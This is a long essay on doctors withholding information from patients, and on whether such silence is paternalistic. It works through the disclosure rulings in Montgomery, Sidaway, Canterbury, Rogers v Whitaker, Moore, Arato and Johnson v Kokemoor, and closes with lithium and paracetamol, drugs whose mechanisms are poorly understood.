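Doctors who hide a diagnosis often misjudge what the patient wants. Dina McLellan, a Scottish obstetrician, was probably right about what her patients would choose if she told them the risk of a vaginal birth, and that was why she didn't tell them. She explained this in court after a birth had gone badly wrong. The UK Supreme Court's decision in the case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), changed British law on who decides what a patient needs to know.

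Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, especially around the shoulders. The shoulders can then get stuck in the mother's pelvis after the head has come out, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. The risk for diabetic mothers was 9–10%. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that her baby was larger than usual, but didn't mention shoulder dystocia or discuss a planned caesarean, which would have avoided that risk.

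In about 70% of cases, staff can free the baby by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. If that fails, they may have to push the head back in and perform an emergency caesarean, or cut through the joint at the front of her pelvis. About 11% of the mothers haemorrhage afterwards and 3.8% suffer the most severe kind of tear.

Serious injury to the child is much rarer. The judges put the risk of nerve damage in the arm at about 0.2%, and the risk that a trapped umbilical cord will deprive the baby of oxygen, causing cerebral palsy or death, at less than 0.1%. The 0.2% seems to be a share of the births with shoulder dystocia, which would make the risk about 1 in 5,000 for all vaginal births to diabetic mothers. However, a later passage refers simply to a risk of 1 in 500.

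Montgomery told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan had decided to offer a caesarean if she expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg. She estimated that it would weigh 3.9 kg at 38 weeks, but she planned to induce labour five days later than that. She later accepted that an estimate for the planned day would have been over 4 kg. She also decided against a further scan, because the scans were making Montgomery anxious. That decision kept both women from learning more, but it wasn't withholding, since nobody knew what the scan would show.

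During the birth, the baby's shoulder got stuck when his head was half out. McLellan had never dealt with this before, and she took 12 minutes to deliver him. The lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and he also has a paralysed arm. A planned caesarean would have spared him both injuries.

### The obstetrician's reason

McLellan defended her silence by saying she thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small. She also thought that any diabetic woman who heard about shoulder dystocia would ask for a caesarean, and that "it's not in the maternal interests for women to have caesarean sections".

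If McLellan had defended her silence only by citing the size of the risk, she could have claimed that the risk was irrelevant. But she withheld it because she was sure that it would change what her patients chose, so by her own account it was relevant. The decision was also Montgomery's to make, since she would have been given a caesarean if she had asked for one. McLellan stayed silent for what she took to be Montgomery's good. All four definitions of paternalism therefore cover her silence.

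McLellan could have replied that women would choose a caesarean out of fear. Perhaps women who hear of a rare injury to a baby misunderstand their situation, like the patient who thinks "nuclei" means radioactivity.

The figures don't support this reply. The judges described the risk of a planned caesarean as extremely small for the mother and virtually non-existent for the baby. Suppose a woman prefers a straightforward vaginal birth to a caesarean, but much prefers a caesarean to a birth with shoulder dystocia. If the risk of dystocia is 9–10%, she should choose the caesarean if the second preference is more than about nine or ten times as strong as the first. Many women who understand the figures would say that it is, others would disagree, and medical training can't settle who is right.

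Lady Hale, one of the seven judges, suspected that McLellan was acting on a belief that vaginal birth is morally better, rather than making a medical judgement. If so, her motive was partly moral disapproval rather than concern for her patient, although in court she gave the mother's interests as her reason.

McLellan's reason for not disclosing the risk also helped decide a separate part of the case. To win damages, Montgomery had to show that she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known the risk. The Scottish trial judge didn't believe she would have. The UK Supreme Court overruled him, largely because McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for one.

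### Three tests of what a patient should hear

British courts had taken their approach from *Sidaway v Bethlem Royal Hospital and the Maudsley Hospital Health Authority* (1985), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In 1974 Mrs Sidaway had a neck operation to relieve persistent pain, with a 1–2% risk of damage to a nerve root or the spinal cord. The risk to the cord alone was under 1%. Her surgeon probably warned her about the nerve root but not about the cord, and the operation left her partly paralysed. He died before the trial, so nobody could ask him why. Even her own expert agreed that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would have said no more than her surgeon did, and she lost.

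Three of the five judges relied on the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. Under this test, a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors do something different.

Montgomery lost twice in Scotland under this professional test. Her two experts thought that proper practice required McLellan to discuss the risk, though one of them softened that view under cross-examination. The health board's two experts thought McLellan's silence was acceptable, and the defence needs the support of only one responsible body of doctors. A judge could override medical opinion where there was a substantial risk of grave harm, such as a 10% risk of a stroke, but the Scottish judges thought the risk of grave injury to the baby was far too small to justify doing so.

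In the United States, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) had already based doctors' duty to disclose risks on what a reasonable patient would find significant, rather than on medical custom. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist, had spinal surgery for back pain in 1959. His surgeon, William Spence, put the risk of paralysis at about 1% but hadn't mentioned it, because he thought such news could put patients off surgery they needed or upset them so much that the operation failed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he couldn't move his legs. The cause remained in dispute, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the case back for a jury trial.

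They doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients. A doctor who testified to one might only be giving his own opinion, or might assume that doctors customarily said nothing when they had no custom at all. They also rejected a test based purely on what the individual patient would have found significant, because his doctor could hardly know that in advance, and a patient who is already paralysed will believe that a warning would have led him to refuse the treatment.

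The reasonable-patient test gives a different answer in Montgomery's case from the one the Scottish judges reached. Lady Hale thought any reasonable mother would want to take the risks into account. The result also depends on which event counts as the risk. The Scottish judges had considered only grave injury to the child, while the UK Supreme Court considered the 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, which is dangerous and frightening for the mother even if the baby is unharmed.

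In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia added a test based on the actual patient. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since injuring it at age nine. In 1984 Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, operated on it to improve its appearance and, he hoped, its sight. She then developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, and lost her sight in that eye. The condition occurs in about one in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more often after an old injury like hers.

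Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about possible complications and had even asked whether something could cover her good eye during the operation. She never asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other, and some doctors thought Rogers needed to mention sympathetic ophthalmia only if she had asked that exact question. The judges called that opinion curious. They held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

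The UK Supreme Court adopted this two-part test, and meeting either part is enough. Montgomery's case meets both, because she had repeatedly told McLellan she was worried about delivering such a large baby. The Scottish courts had held that McLellan would have had to explain the risks if Montgomery had asked specific questions, but not in response to general worries. The Supreme Court replied that the patients who know least need the information most and are least able to ask for it.

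Each test can be applied to all four patients:

| Patient and undisclosed risk | What responsible doctors would disclose | What a reasonable patient would find significant | What this patient would find significant, as far as her or his doctor should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery: shoulder dystocia, 9–10% | Silence allowed | Disclose | Disclose |
| Sidaway: spinal cord damage, under 1% | Silence allowed | Not proved | No evidence of a special concern |
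| Canterbury: paralysis, about 1% | No evidence of medical custom | For a jury to decide | No evidence of a special concern |
| Whitaker: blindness, about 1 in 14,000 | Silence allowed | Arguably disclose | Disclose |

The size of a risk doesn't settle whether a doctor must disclose it. Whitaker's risk was by far the smallest, but it threatened the only eye she could see with.

Rogers testified that it hadn't occurred to him to mention the condition. If so, he wasn't being paternalistic, and he may not have withheld anything, since withholding has to be done knowingly. The court still held him liable. The legal tests concern whether the patient had the facts she needed, so a forgetful doctor can fail them as badly as a paternalistic one.

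### Significance and choice

Whitaker's case doesn't quite fit a strict measure of relevance. If she chose by expected utility, a risk of 1 in 14,000 would change her decision only if she thought total blindness was about 14,000 times as bad as the operation's other effects were good, on average. That could be true if she was close to indifferent about the operation, which had other risks and which she didn't need. The trial judge found that she would have refused it if she had known. It is easy to see why a woman with one good eye would want to hear about this risk before deciding, even if one doubts that finding or skips the arithmetic.

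"Attach significance to" is a looser standard than "choose differently because of". Courts use the looser standard to decide whether the doctor should have spoken. They then decide whether the patient can recover damages by asking what she would have done if told. The D.C. Circuit asked instead what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. This guards against hindsight, but a patient with unusual yet sincere values may get no damages.

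The reasonable-patient test fits an individual patient more closely when judges count more facts about her as part of her "position". Whitaker's single good eye clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a patient's values do. A woman who dreads hoarseness because she reads aloud every night to her blind husband isn't in an unusual medical position, and a judge who imagines a reasonable patient may not think of her. The Australian test protects her only if her doctor knows or should know about the reading.

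In Sidaway's case, Lord Scarman thought the right test "as a matter of ethics" was what the particular patient would find significant. He settled for what a reasonable patient would find significant because he thought courts couldn't reliably find out what was in an individual's mind. Doctors don't have the same excuse, since they can ask the patient before the operation, before an injury or a lawsuit could influence her answer.

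### Whether the professional test is paternalistic

Under the professional test, doctors as a group decide what any one of them may withhold from a patient. Lord Diplock defended this in the House of Lords on openly paternalistic grounds, arguing that the only effect mentioning a risk can have on a patient is to deter her from treatment her doctor believes is in her interest. He accepted that a judge, as "a highly educated man of experience", would naturally want to know the risks of his own operation, and thought a doctor would tell any patient who asked. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, but her doctor did not tell her about the risk of a vaginal birth.

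The professional test can also turn one doctor's paternalism into a legal standard. Gerald Mason, one of the health board's experts, pointed out that warnings would make most women request a caesarean, which was McLellan's own reason for not warning Montgomery. When the Scottish judges deferred to responsible medical opinion, they were partly deferring to the same view, held by more doctors. The UK Supreme Court also objected that a doctor's inclination to tell patients about risks doesn't come from medical science, so the test can protect differences in how much doctors respect their patients.

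The test isn't paternalistic by definition, though. If every responsible doctor told patients about all serious risks, a court applying it would require every doctor to do so. Lord Bridge supported a version of it for mostly practical reasons. He accepted that patients had a right to decide, but he thought that a doctor couldn't bring each of them up to his own level of medical knowledge, that courts needed evidence of what doctors normally disclose, and that "a reasonable person in the patient's position" was too vague a standard to make results predictable. He also worried that a patient would give a remote risk too much weight if her doctor volunteered it, which is closer to Diplock's argument.

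Whether the professional test is indirectly paternalistic therefore depends on why doctors withhold a risk. If they leave it out because their patients already know about it, deferring to them does little harm. In Montgomery's case, the doctors expected their patients to care about the risk, so deferring to them meant accepting their paternalism. The test is a poor safeguard against this because it requires the support of only one responsible body of doctors, which lets the respectable group that discloses least set the minimum for everyone.

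Doctors can fairly reply that somebody has to choose which risks to mention. The D.C. Circuit itself refused to require full disclosure, and thought doctors needn't mention dangers that ordinary people know about, such as infection after surgery. The UK Supreme Court said a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by bombarding a patient with technical information. Under every test the doctor makes the first selection, because she usually knows the risks and the patient doesn't. Diplock asked who decides which real risks a patient must hear about. If a judge decides by imagining a reasonable patient, the actual patient still doesn't choose what she is told.

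Doctors can't avoid leaving out some facts because they expect the patient to have no use for them, such as the physics of the scanner. They may be wrong about what matters to her, but they aren't trying to control what she decides. McLellan, however, left out shoulder dystocia to prevent a particular decision. Doctors can avoid withholding facts for that reason, and the reasonable-patient test forbids it unless therapeutic privilege applies.

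### McCulloch and the choice of alternatives

The 2015 ruling also obliged doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments, but it didn't settle who decides which ones are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court had to answer that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had twice seen a man in hospital with chest pains, who later died. According to *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024), a note in the Modern Law Review, the claim was that she should have considered anti-inflammatory drugs for pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and discussed them with him. She hadn't, because in her professional judgement they weren't appropriate.

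The judges unanimously held that the professional test applies, rather than making the answer depend on the patient's own circumstances and values. If a doctor concludes that a treatment isn't a reasonable option, and a responsible body of doctors would agree, she doesn't have to mention it. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a summary from a set of barristers, adds that a doctor can't mention only the treatments she prefers. If she thinks an operation and a drug are both reasonable, she must mention the drug even if she would choose the operation.

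There is a good argument for the ruling. Nobody thinks a doctor must offer a treatment that she believes won't work, and Lady Hale had already said in Montgomery's case that a patient can't force a doctor to do so. If the treatment isn't available, whether to have it doesn't seem to be the patient's decision.

However, the patient can also decide to see another doctor. The professional test needs only one responsible body of opinion, so equally responsible doctors elsewhere may be prescribing a treatment that her doctor never mentioned. She might go to one of them if she knew this, so it is relevant to a decision that is certainly hers. Deciding what is reasonable can also involve value judgements. Medical evidence can show whether a drug reduces pain, but whether the relief is worth a given risk of side effects depends partly on how much the patient minds the pain.

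McLellan probably couldn't have used this ruling to defend herself. She offered caesareans to diabetic mothers when she expected a large enough baby, and she would have given Montgomery one on request, so she regarded it as a reasonable option. If she and a responsible body of obstetricians had instead thought caesareans inappropriate for babies under 4.5 kg, she wouldn't have had to propose one. But she would still have had to disclose the 9–10% risk, and most women who heard it would have asked what else they could do. The duty to disclose risks therefore limits how much doctors can hide by calling an alternative unreasonable. It gives less protection to someone like the man with chest pains if his doctor recommends no risky treatment, because he then hears no warning that might lead him to ask about other treatments.

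### Law and practice

Better rules don't guarantee that doctors tell patients more. The General Medical Council's 1998 guidance was broadly similar to the guidance that the UK Supreme Court quoted with approval in 2015, yet in 1999 McLellan still routinely did not mention shoulder dystocia. The judges hoped that a legal duty would make even hurried or uncommunicative doctors stop and talk to their patients. As evidence that doctors could do this, they cited countries that already had such a duty, where practice had "presumably adjusted". The judges were assuming this, and doctors' own accounts of what they tell patients wouldn't be enough to confirm it.

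It is also hard to credit the ruling with every later improvement. English judges had largely stopped applying the professional test to warnings before 2015. By 2011 the national guidelines already recommended that doctors offer a planned caesarean to any woman who still found a vaginal birth unacceptable after discussion and support.

The law of negligence gives doctors a fairly weak reason to change, because a patient can claim damages only if the undisclosed risk happens and harms her. If an obstetrician fails to warn 1,000 diabetic women about shoulder dystocia, at least 900 of them will probably give birth without it. They lose the same choice Montgomery lost but can't sue, and unless somebody tells them about the risk afterwards, they have no reason to complain.

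## Moore's cells and Arato's survival odds

Montgomery, Sidaway, Canterbury and Whitaker all complained that a doctor hadn't told them about a risk of the treatment. Patients may also want to know whether their doctor stands to gain from a recommendation, or how long they are likely to live. In the early 1990s, California's highest court ruled that doctors must disclose a research or financial interest that may affect their judgement, but it refused to make them disclose survival odds.

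### A doctor with plans for his patient's spleen

John Moore learned in 1976 that he had hairy-cell leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. David Golde, his doctor at the UCLA Medical Center, told him that he had reason to fear for his life and that removing his spleen would slow the disease. Moore signed the consent form. Before the operation, Golde and a researcher arranged, without telling Moore, to take parts of the spleen to a separate research unit for work unrelated to his care.

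These facts come from Moore's own complaint. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court had to assume they were true, because there had been no trial and the question was only whether Moore had grounds to sue.

Over the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles several times so that Golde could take samples of his blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde told him that his health required these visits. Moore's white blood cells made unusually large amounts of certain proteins that regulate the immune system, which made it easier to find the genes responsible. Golde used the cells to develop a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely, and the university obtained a patent on it. A biotechnology company gave Golde the rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.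 A drug company later joined the deal, and the payment rose by $110,000. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, Golde and his colleagues repeatedly told him they had none.

Golde's plans didn't change what the operation would do to Moore. His spleen was grossly enlarged, and his condition improved after it was removed. The judges still held that Golde's interest was material. A doctor decides what to recommend by weighing the benefits to the patient against the burdens. If he also wants the patient's cells for research, he may take that into account, perhaps without realising it, and order a procedure that does the patient little or no good. A reasonable patient would want to know this before agreeing.

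Golde argued that research on cells that have already left the body can't affect the patient's health. The judges accepted this argument when a doctor thinks of the research only after recommending the procedure. They therefore ruled that Moore couldn't sue over his first blood tests, since he hadn't claimed that Golde already had plans for his cells at that point. Golde did have such plans by the day of the operation.

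Such an interest can be relevant even in the strict sense, because learning of it can change what the patient would choose. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of all possible trips to Los Angeles would be useful to Moore's health. A doctor with no outside interest recommends 90% of the useful trips and 10% of the useless ones, so 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% of the trips he recommends are useful. A doctor who wants the samples also recommends 90% of the useful trips, but 60% of the useless ones, so only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60% of the trips he recommends are useful. If Moore thinks the journey worthwhile only when it is at least 75% likely to help, he should take the first doctor's advice and ignore the second's, though his illness is the same in both cases.

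The same bias would hardly have mattered for the operation. If 95% of patients in Moore's condition need their spleen removed, the disinterested doctor is right 99% of the time when he recommends removal, and the doctor who wants the spleen is right 97% of the time. Moore would have agreed either way. Justice Mosk made a similar point in his dissent. To win damages, Moore would have to show that neither he nor any reasonably prudent person in his position would have agreed to the operation if Golde had disclosed his plans. Mosk called the threat of such a lawsuit "largely a paper tiger" because no jury was likely to believe this about an operation that had saved or at least prolonged Moore's life.

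But Moore had other decisions to make, and Golde's interest was relevant to all of them. He could have asked for a second opinion, had the same operation at another hospital, or agreed to it on condition that Golde not use the spleen once it was removed.

The judges also considered a paternalistic argument for silence, that learning about the doctor's interests might distract a patient from what his health requires. California law already had a form of therapeutic privilege, but the judges reserved it for doctors acting solely in the patient's interests. A doctor who orders a procedure partly to further his research can't defend his silence by saying that the patient might object to the research. This seems right, because he would be deciding whether silence is best for the patient while certainly benefiting from it himself.

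### Arato's odds

Miklos Arato was a 42-year-old electrical contractor who also developed real estate. In July 1980 a surgeon removing his failing kidney found a tumour on his pancreas, cut it out and referred him to a group of cancer specialists. On his first visit, Arato filled in a questionnaire of about 150 questions. In answer to one, he said he wished to be told the truth about his condition rather than have the doctor "bear the burden" for him.

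The specialists, led by Melvin Avedon, recommended chemotherapy and radiation. In trials, this combination had extended some pancreatic cancer patients' lives by several months. According to the California Supreme Court's *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), the doctors testified that they told Arato and his wife that most people with the disease die of it and that he was at serious risk of a recurrence, which would be incurable. They also said the treatment was unproven in cases like his and that he could refuse it. They gave him no figures. His family later claimed that only 5–10% of patients with pancreatic cancer live for five years.

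Arato accepted the treatment. The cancer returned the following spring, and he died in July 1981, a year and four days after the operation. His wife and children sued. They said that if he had known the odds, he would have refused the treatment, spent his last months at peace with his family and put his affairs in order. Instead, his contracting business failed and his estate suffered large property and tax losses.

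There is some evidence that the figures wouldn't have changed what Arato did. In March 1981 he read in the Los Angeles Times that only 1% of men and 2% of women with pancreatic cancer survive for five years. He showed the article to his doctors, continued chemotherapy and apparently made no changes to his business or will. But by then he had been through months of treatment, and tests had shown no sign of cancer. His wife also testified that one of the doctors told him the statistics didn't apply to him, though the doctor denied this.

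The jury found that the doctors had disclosed everything relevant to the treatment decision. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, partly because it thought warning a patient of a recurrence was "meaningless" without some indication of how deadly his cancer was. The California Supreme Court unanimously restored the verdict.

The court's main reason was that patients and their circumstances vary too much for judges to require doctors to disclose any particular kind of fact. It said a jury should decide whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would have found the missing fact significant when accepting or refusing treatment. Arato's jury could have decided that survival odds met this test, and it found for the doctors.

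The judges also thought that statistics from large groups are of little use in predicting what will happen to one patient. There were reasons to think Arato's chances were better than average. Most pancreatic cancers have spread by the time anyone finds them, but his surgeon found the tumour by chance and removed it with a margin that looked clear of cancer. But every figure for a medical risk comes from a group, so this limitation is a reason to explain the figure rather than leave it out. The doctors could have told him that fewer than one patient in ten lives for five years and that his chances were probably better because they had found the tumour early.

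The judges in Arato's case repeated a remark from Moore's case that a doctor is not the patient's financial adviser. The duty to disclose exists to protect a patient's control over his own body. Golde had to reveal his shares because they might have biased his advice, and it didn't matter whether Moore could have made money from his own cells. The same principle counted against the family's claim for Arato's business losses.

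Survival odds can also matter to the choice of treatment. Suppose that a man's six months of chemotherapy are each half as good as an ordinary month, so he loses the equivalent of three good months. If he believes the treatment gives him an extra one-in-ten chance of living another twenty years, he expects to gain two years from it. If the most he can hope for is four more months at the end of his life, he gains at most one month overall, and he might prefer to have his good months now. Knowing the odds helps him judge which hope is realistic. A dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal, in a passage that the legal research site Alexi reproduces, argued that the family's real complaint was that the doctors hadn't been more explicit about how soon Arato was likely to die, and not about the chemotherapy.

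The California Supreme Court classed survival odds as additional information, because they aren't a risk of the treatment. Doctors in California must disclose such information only if a skilled practitioner would do so in the same circumstances. The ruling brings back the professional test for a fact that many patients would want more than any other. Two experts for the defence said that doctors shouldn't give specific figures for pancreatic cancer unless the patient asks for them directly, but the family's expert said that good practice required disclosing them in Arato's case.

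### Lawful but paternalistic

The doctors had different reasons for not giving Arato the figures. His surgeon thought he was too anxious to hear them. If the odds mattered to any decision Arato had to make, withholding them for that reason was as clearly paternalistic as hiding a tumour from a patient.

Avedon's reason is harder to classify. He thought patients like Arato "wanted to be told the truth, but did not want a cold shower", and that hearing very high death rates could take away all their hope of a cure. He said he gave them chances to ask harder questions and waited to see whether they did. The doctors said that in more than 70 visits over a year, neither Arato nor his wife asked how long he had to live. Avedon therefore claimed to be following Arato's wishes, much like the Japanese doctors whom Specker Sullivan calls maternalistic.

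Avedon may have been right. Some people do avoid the subject of their own death, and a tick on a form with 150 questions, made on a first visit, isn't a request for percentages. But it was Arato's only explicit statement on the matter, and it suggested that he wanted to know. His wife testified that the doctors had told him he was "clear" of cancer and that the couple thought he was cured. If so, he didn't ask how long he had left because he saw no reason to. Avedon could have told Arato that some patients like to hear the figures and others don't, and asked which he preferred. Since he didn't, his silence was probably paternalistic too, though more mildly than the surgeon's.

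The California Supreme Court gave the questionnaire no legal weight. It accepted that a patient can waive the right to be informed, but it didn't see how a request for the truth could increase what the doctors had to tell him. This has some logic, since a doctor must disclose all material facts whether or not the patient asks for the truth, but the request can affect which facts are material. Under the two-part test in Whitaker's and Montgomery's cases, materiality also depends on the actual patient's known concerns, and Arato's doctors had his questionnaire answer on file.

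The trial judge had also told the jury that a doctor's primary duty is to do what is best for his patient. Alexi quotes the Court of Appeal's objection that this implied the doctor "ultimately knows what is best" and may limit what he discloses. The California Supreme Court agreed that the sentence misstated the law, but thought it too short to have misled the jury.

So the ruling doesn't show that the doctors respected Arato's judgement. The jury had to decide whether he knew enough to choose his treatment, and a patient can know enough for that even if his doctors decide for him how much he can bear to hear about his death.

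### A surgeon's inexperience

Donna Johnson had a scan because of her headaches. Richard Kokemoor, a neurosurgeon in a small Wisconsin community, found an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, at the back of her brain. It wasn't causing the headaches, but it was growing, and he recommended an operation to clip it. In October 1990 he clipped it successfully, but the operation left Johnson unable to walk or control her bladder and bowels.

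The evidence in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) included a patient's question to her surgeon about his experience. According to her witnesses, he first said he had performed the operation "several" times, and when she asked what that meant, he said "dozens" and "lots of times". In fact, he had operated on aneurysms in the same place as hers only twice, and never on one as large. The 30 aneurysms he had operated on during his training were all at the front of the brain, where her experts said the surgery is much simpler.

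He also told her that the risk of death or serious impairment was 2%, which he later defended as the average for all aneurysms. He said he had warned her that her own risk was higher, though he couldn't say by how much. The other estimates at the trial were all higher:

| Estimate for an aneurysm like Johnson's | Risk of death or serious impairment |
|---|---|
| One of the world's best aneurysm surgeons | 10.7% |
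| Articles that Kokemoor read before operating | about 15% |
| A surgeon with Kokemoor's experience, according to her experts | 20–30%, and closer to 30% |
| Kokemoor's own experts | 5–10% |

Kokemoor testified that he had put the risk of leaving the aneurysm alone at 2% a year. On his figures, having the operation was no more dangerous than waiting one year. If the operation's risk was really 30%, she would have had to wait between 17 and 18 years to run an equal risk of a rupture. At 10.7%, the figure is about five and a half years. (This treats a rupture and a disastrous operation as equally bad, and ignores the fact that the operation's harm comes at once.)

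She could therefore have refused surgery or had it elsewhere. The Mayo Clinic, a large and much better equipped medical centre, was 90 miles away. Kokemoor argued that she knew she could go to another hospital. The judges agreed but found this irrelevant, because she stayed with him believing that the surgery was routine and that it didn't matter who performed it.

He also argued that doctors have to disclose the risks of a treatment, not the risks of a particular doctor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this, because the choice between two surgeons with very different success rates is a choice between treatments. If an operation goes badly for 10% of patients in general but for 40% of one surgeon's patients, it would be absurd to require that surgeon to disclose the 10% but not the 40%.

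The case was about what Johnson knew, and the judges didn't decide why Kokemoor exaggerated his experience. He may have wanted the work, or believed his own figures. If he was protecting his reputation, he resembles the surgeon who hides his 20% rate from the singer, except that Johnson asked him directly and got a false answer.

### Treatment, source and the rest of life

These cases involve three kinds of fact: facts about the treatment, such as its risks; facts about the person who recommends it, such as his shares or lack of practice; and facts that matter to the rest of the patient's life, such as how long she has to live. A fact can be of more than one kind. Kokemoor's inexperience made the operation riskier and also gave Johnson a reason to doubt his estimate of the risk. Golde's plans are a purer example of the second kind, because they affected only how far Moore should have trusted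 the advice, not the risks of the operation.

| Fact about | Silence is paternalistic if | Silence is self-serving if | Silence is neither if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment | McLellan hides the risk of shoulder dystocia so that a patient won't choose a caesarean | A surgeon doesn't mention an equally good drug because he earns more from operating | A doctor skips the physics of the scanner because it has no bearing on the choice |
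| Its source | A surgeon hides his inexperience because he fears that the patient will delay an urgent operation to look for someone better | Golde hides his shares so that Moore keeps coming back | A doctor doesn't mention an interest too small to affect his advice |
| The patient's wider life | Arato's surgeon keeps the odds from him because he is anxious | A doctor avoids the subject of death because she can't face the conversation | A doctor has no idea that the fact matters to the patient, or the patient has asked not to hear it |

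Silence about the source is the most likely to be self-serving, because the doctor deciding whether to speak has his own income or reputation at stake. He may also have a kind reason. The surgeon who fears a delay may be right that it would be dangerous, but staying silent also keeps him a patient he would otherwise lose, so neither he nor anyone else can be sure which reason moved him. He could tell her how few of these operations he has done and why he thinks waiting would be worse.

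Doctors who withhold survival odds usually act less from self-interest, and more from kindness, than Moore's doctor did. Arato's doctors gained little from his ignorance beyond avoiding some painful conversations. A kind doctor can still do serious damage, because he sees the patient's fear but doesn't know about the unfinished will or the business that needs a buyer.

### Whether the duty to disclose has a limit

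Kokemoor warned that if he had to tell a patient she might do better elsewhere, the duty to inform would have no logical stopping point. This worry is fair, because nearly every surgeon has a colleague with better results, and nearly every doctor has some interest in treating patients, even if it is only the fee.

The judges in both states answered that doctors must disclose only material facts. In Moore's case, the California Supreme Court said that a research interest might play so small a part in recommending a procedure that, like a remote risk, it needn't be mentioned. The instructions to Arato's jury also excluded facts that people commonly appreciate, which should include the surgeon's fee. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought that telling a patient about better surgeons would be irrelevant in the vast majority of simpler cases. Johnson's case was a rare exception because, according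 to both experts and medical articles, a surgeon's experience made a large difference to the risk. Wisconsin law at the time also exempted extremely remote possibilities and technical details that a patient probably wouldn't understand.

This answer works well when the difference is either large or trivial. Almost no one would travel 90 miles to reduce a risk from 2.5% to 2%, but almost everyone would to reduce it from 30% to 10.7%. The judges declined to set a threshold, so for differences in between, the doctor has to guess what a jury will think after something has gone wrong.

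Surgeons' own figures can also mislead. If 2 of a surgeon's 20 patients have died, his observed death rate is 10%, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. He may also have taken the most difficult cases. The Wisconsin judges accepted that doctors won't always have to give comparative statistics. Without any, Kokemoor could still have told his patient that he had performed this operation twice, never on an aneurysm as large as hers, and that surgeons at the Mayo Clinic did it more often.

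Outside medical treatment, the California Supreme Court limited a doctor's duty to disclose by subject rather than by importance. A doctor may not misrepresent an illness, but he has no duty to disclose a fact merely because it affects the patient's money or plans. This rule is easier to apply than a test of materiality, and it spares doctors from having to ask every patient about his tax position. But it treats the news that a patient will probably die soon like any other fact with financial consequences, even though almost every adult would have something to arrange. Avedon could have guessed, without knowing anything about real estate, that a 42-year-old with a business and two children might want to make plans.

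The judges could have kept doctors from having to pay for failed businesses and still expected them to offer the odds.

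## Drugs whose mechanism nobody explains

None of the patients in these lawsuits complained that a doctor hadn't explained how a treatment worked. Doctors often leave this out. A patient can take lithium for bipolar disorder for thirty years, or paracetamol (acetaminophen in North America) for every headache, without being told what the drug does to nerve cells. Hardly anyone considers this paternalistic, partly because nobody fully understands how either drug works.

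### What researchers know

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium since John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed manic patients. The drug blocks several enzymes, including one that cells need to recycle inositol, a signalling molecule, and GSK-3, which regulates many other proteins. Researchers still don't agree on which of these effects steadies mood, or whether several are needed together.

Researchers have made more progress with paracetamol. The older account was that it reduces the brain's production of prostaglandins, chemicals that increase pain. Later work showed that the body turns some of the drug into AM404, which acts on pain pathways in the brain. *The analgesic paracetamol metabolite AM404 acts peripherally to directly inhibit sodium channels* (Maatuf and colleagues, 2025) reported that in rats, AM404 also stops pain-sensing nerves outside the brain from sending their signals.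 Nobody yet knows how much each effect contributes in people.

Writers on medical ethics often use such drugs as examples, and they sometimes exaggerate the mystery. Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, call paracetamol "causally unexplainable", which is too strong. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) lists aspirin and statins as drugs that doctors used without understanding how they helped. That was true of aspirin for about seventy years, until John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. The description fits statins poorly, because Akira Endo found the first one by looking for a substance that would block an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol.

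Some facts about how a drug works matter to patients. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, and they retain more of both when the body is short of salt or water. A patient taking lithium who starts a low-salt diet or has a bad stomach upset can therefore end up with a toxic amount of it in his blood. His psychiatrist needs to tell him about this risk, or at least tell him not to cut down on salt suddenly.

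### When silence about a mechanism is paternalistic

If nobody knows how lithium steadies mood, a psychiatrist has no explanation to withhold, but he can still withhold the fact that the mechanism is unknown. Some patients would have good reason to care about that. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that knowing how something works helps in predicting when it will work. A woman whose rare disease kept her out of every trial has less to go on if nobody can predict from the mechanism what the drug will do to her.

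Suppose a psychiatrist expects a patient to refuse lithium if told that nobody knows how it works, so he makes up an explanation and tells the patient that it "corrects a chemical imbalance". If he does this for the patient's own good, it is paternalistic on any of the usual definitions.

A psychiatrist may also know about the enzymes and not mention them. This is as innocent as leaving out the physics of the scanner. For nearly all patients, information about the enzymes fails the value-of-information test, because the chances of a relapse or a side effect are the same whichever enzyme is responsible.

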